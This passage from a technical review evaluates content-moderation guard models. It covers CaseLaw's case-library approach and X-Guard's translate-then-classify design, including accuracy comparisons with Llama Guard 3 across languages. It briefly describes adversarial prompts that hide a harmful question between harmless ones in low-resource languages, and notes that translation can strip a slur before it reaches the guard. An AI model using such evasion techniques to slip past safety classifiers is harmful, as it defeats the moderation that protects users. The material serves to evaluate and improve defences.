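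The reported results also don't include separate scores for the 80% of posts whose labels didn't change, but one result suggests a loss on those posts. The revised policy only adds exemptions, which move posts to lower risk levels, so every post that is high-risk under the new policy was also high-risk under the old one. CaseLaw's recall on high-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8%. The change in which posts count as high-risk could explain part of the fall. A more likely explanation is that newly exempted cases in the library outvoted the others on similar posts that were still violations. The system may still have flagged many of those posts at a lower risk level.

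A small library works much less well. Macro F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, compared with 72.3% with 5,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. Recall on the worst-detected label also fell, from 76.6% to 51.4%, when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Foo and Khoo's Singaporean data, about 6% of which is unsafe, would be even more unbalanced.

The summaries also have to be stable, because a different summary can retrieve different cases. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the summaries, the five nearest cases changed between repeated runs for 11.6% of safe posts. With CaseLaw's own summariser, the nearest cases never changed.

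A team with an existing guard could adapt this design by sending unmatched texts to the guard instead of to a person. The library would then apply only to texts that closely resemble a local case, and the team could measure how often it does so on the old test.

### Translation into the guard's original language

Translation lets a team use an English guard on local text without training the guard on the local language. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) does this for 132 languages. A detector sends English text straight to a guard with 3 billion parameters and everything else through a translator first. Prompts that mix languages are translated piece by piece. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models had seen little harmful text, so they fine-tuned theirs on a million translated examples. For languages new to the translator, this raised its BLEU score from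 3.6 to 19.1, which is still poor on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with a reference translation.

X-Guard's accuracy was 97.2% on 500 chatbot responses in English and averaged 70.4% on translations of the same responses across the 132 languages. The guard always judges English text, so the 27-point loss must come from the translations or from the detector.

The English score measures performance in the original language with the whole system in place. The experiments on DynaGuard, AdaGuard, LiSA and CaseLaw don't do this for an add-on. But there is no run without the detector for comparison, and the main results don't include the detector's error rate. The detector could easily send an English message with a few Malay words to the translator by mistake, so a team should measure its error rate on real messages from the team's own users.

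Lemofouet and colleagues' 2026 review states that translating text and then classifying it works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. X-Guard's comparison with Llama Guard 3, a multilingual guard, doesn't establish this:

| Language, accuracy | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
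| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard 3 in four of the seven languages other than English, but its average over the seven was lower, at 77.8% against 79.3%. Llama Guard 3 officially supports all seven, and they include some of the world's best-resourced languages. The test favours X-Guard, because the same panel of AI models labelled both its training data and the test data. The two systems also use different guards, so the scores don't isolate the effect of translation. A fairer experiment would run one multilingual guard on both the original text and its English translation.

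Some evidence supports the review. Upadhayay and Behzadan also wrote 100 prompts that place a question between two harmless ones in other languages, using Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 62%. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support any of these languages, and rough translation may well work better than a guard that handles the language poorly. But the prompts are an artificial attack, so the results are weak evidence of how the guards would classify ordinary messages in Maithili.

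The French result shows a risk of adding translation to a guard that is already multilingual. X-Guard translates everything except English. If a team did the same with Llama Guard 3, the guard would judge every French message from a translation, and the limit based on misrouted English messages wouldn't cover its French verdicts. The team should translate only the languages that the guard handles badly, and measure how often the detector sends messages in other languages to be translated.

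Translation can also remove the harm from a text before it reaches the guard. LionGuard 2's developers suspected that this had happened in their own translated training data. If a translator renders "ceca" as the name of a trade agreement, an English guard cannot detect the slur.
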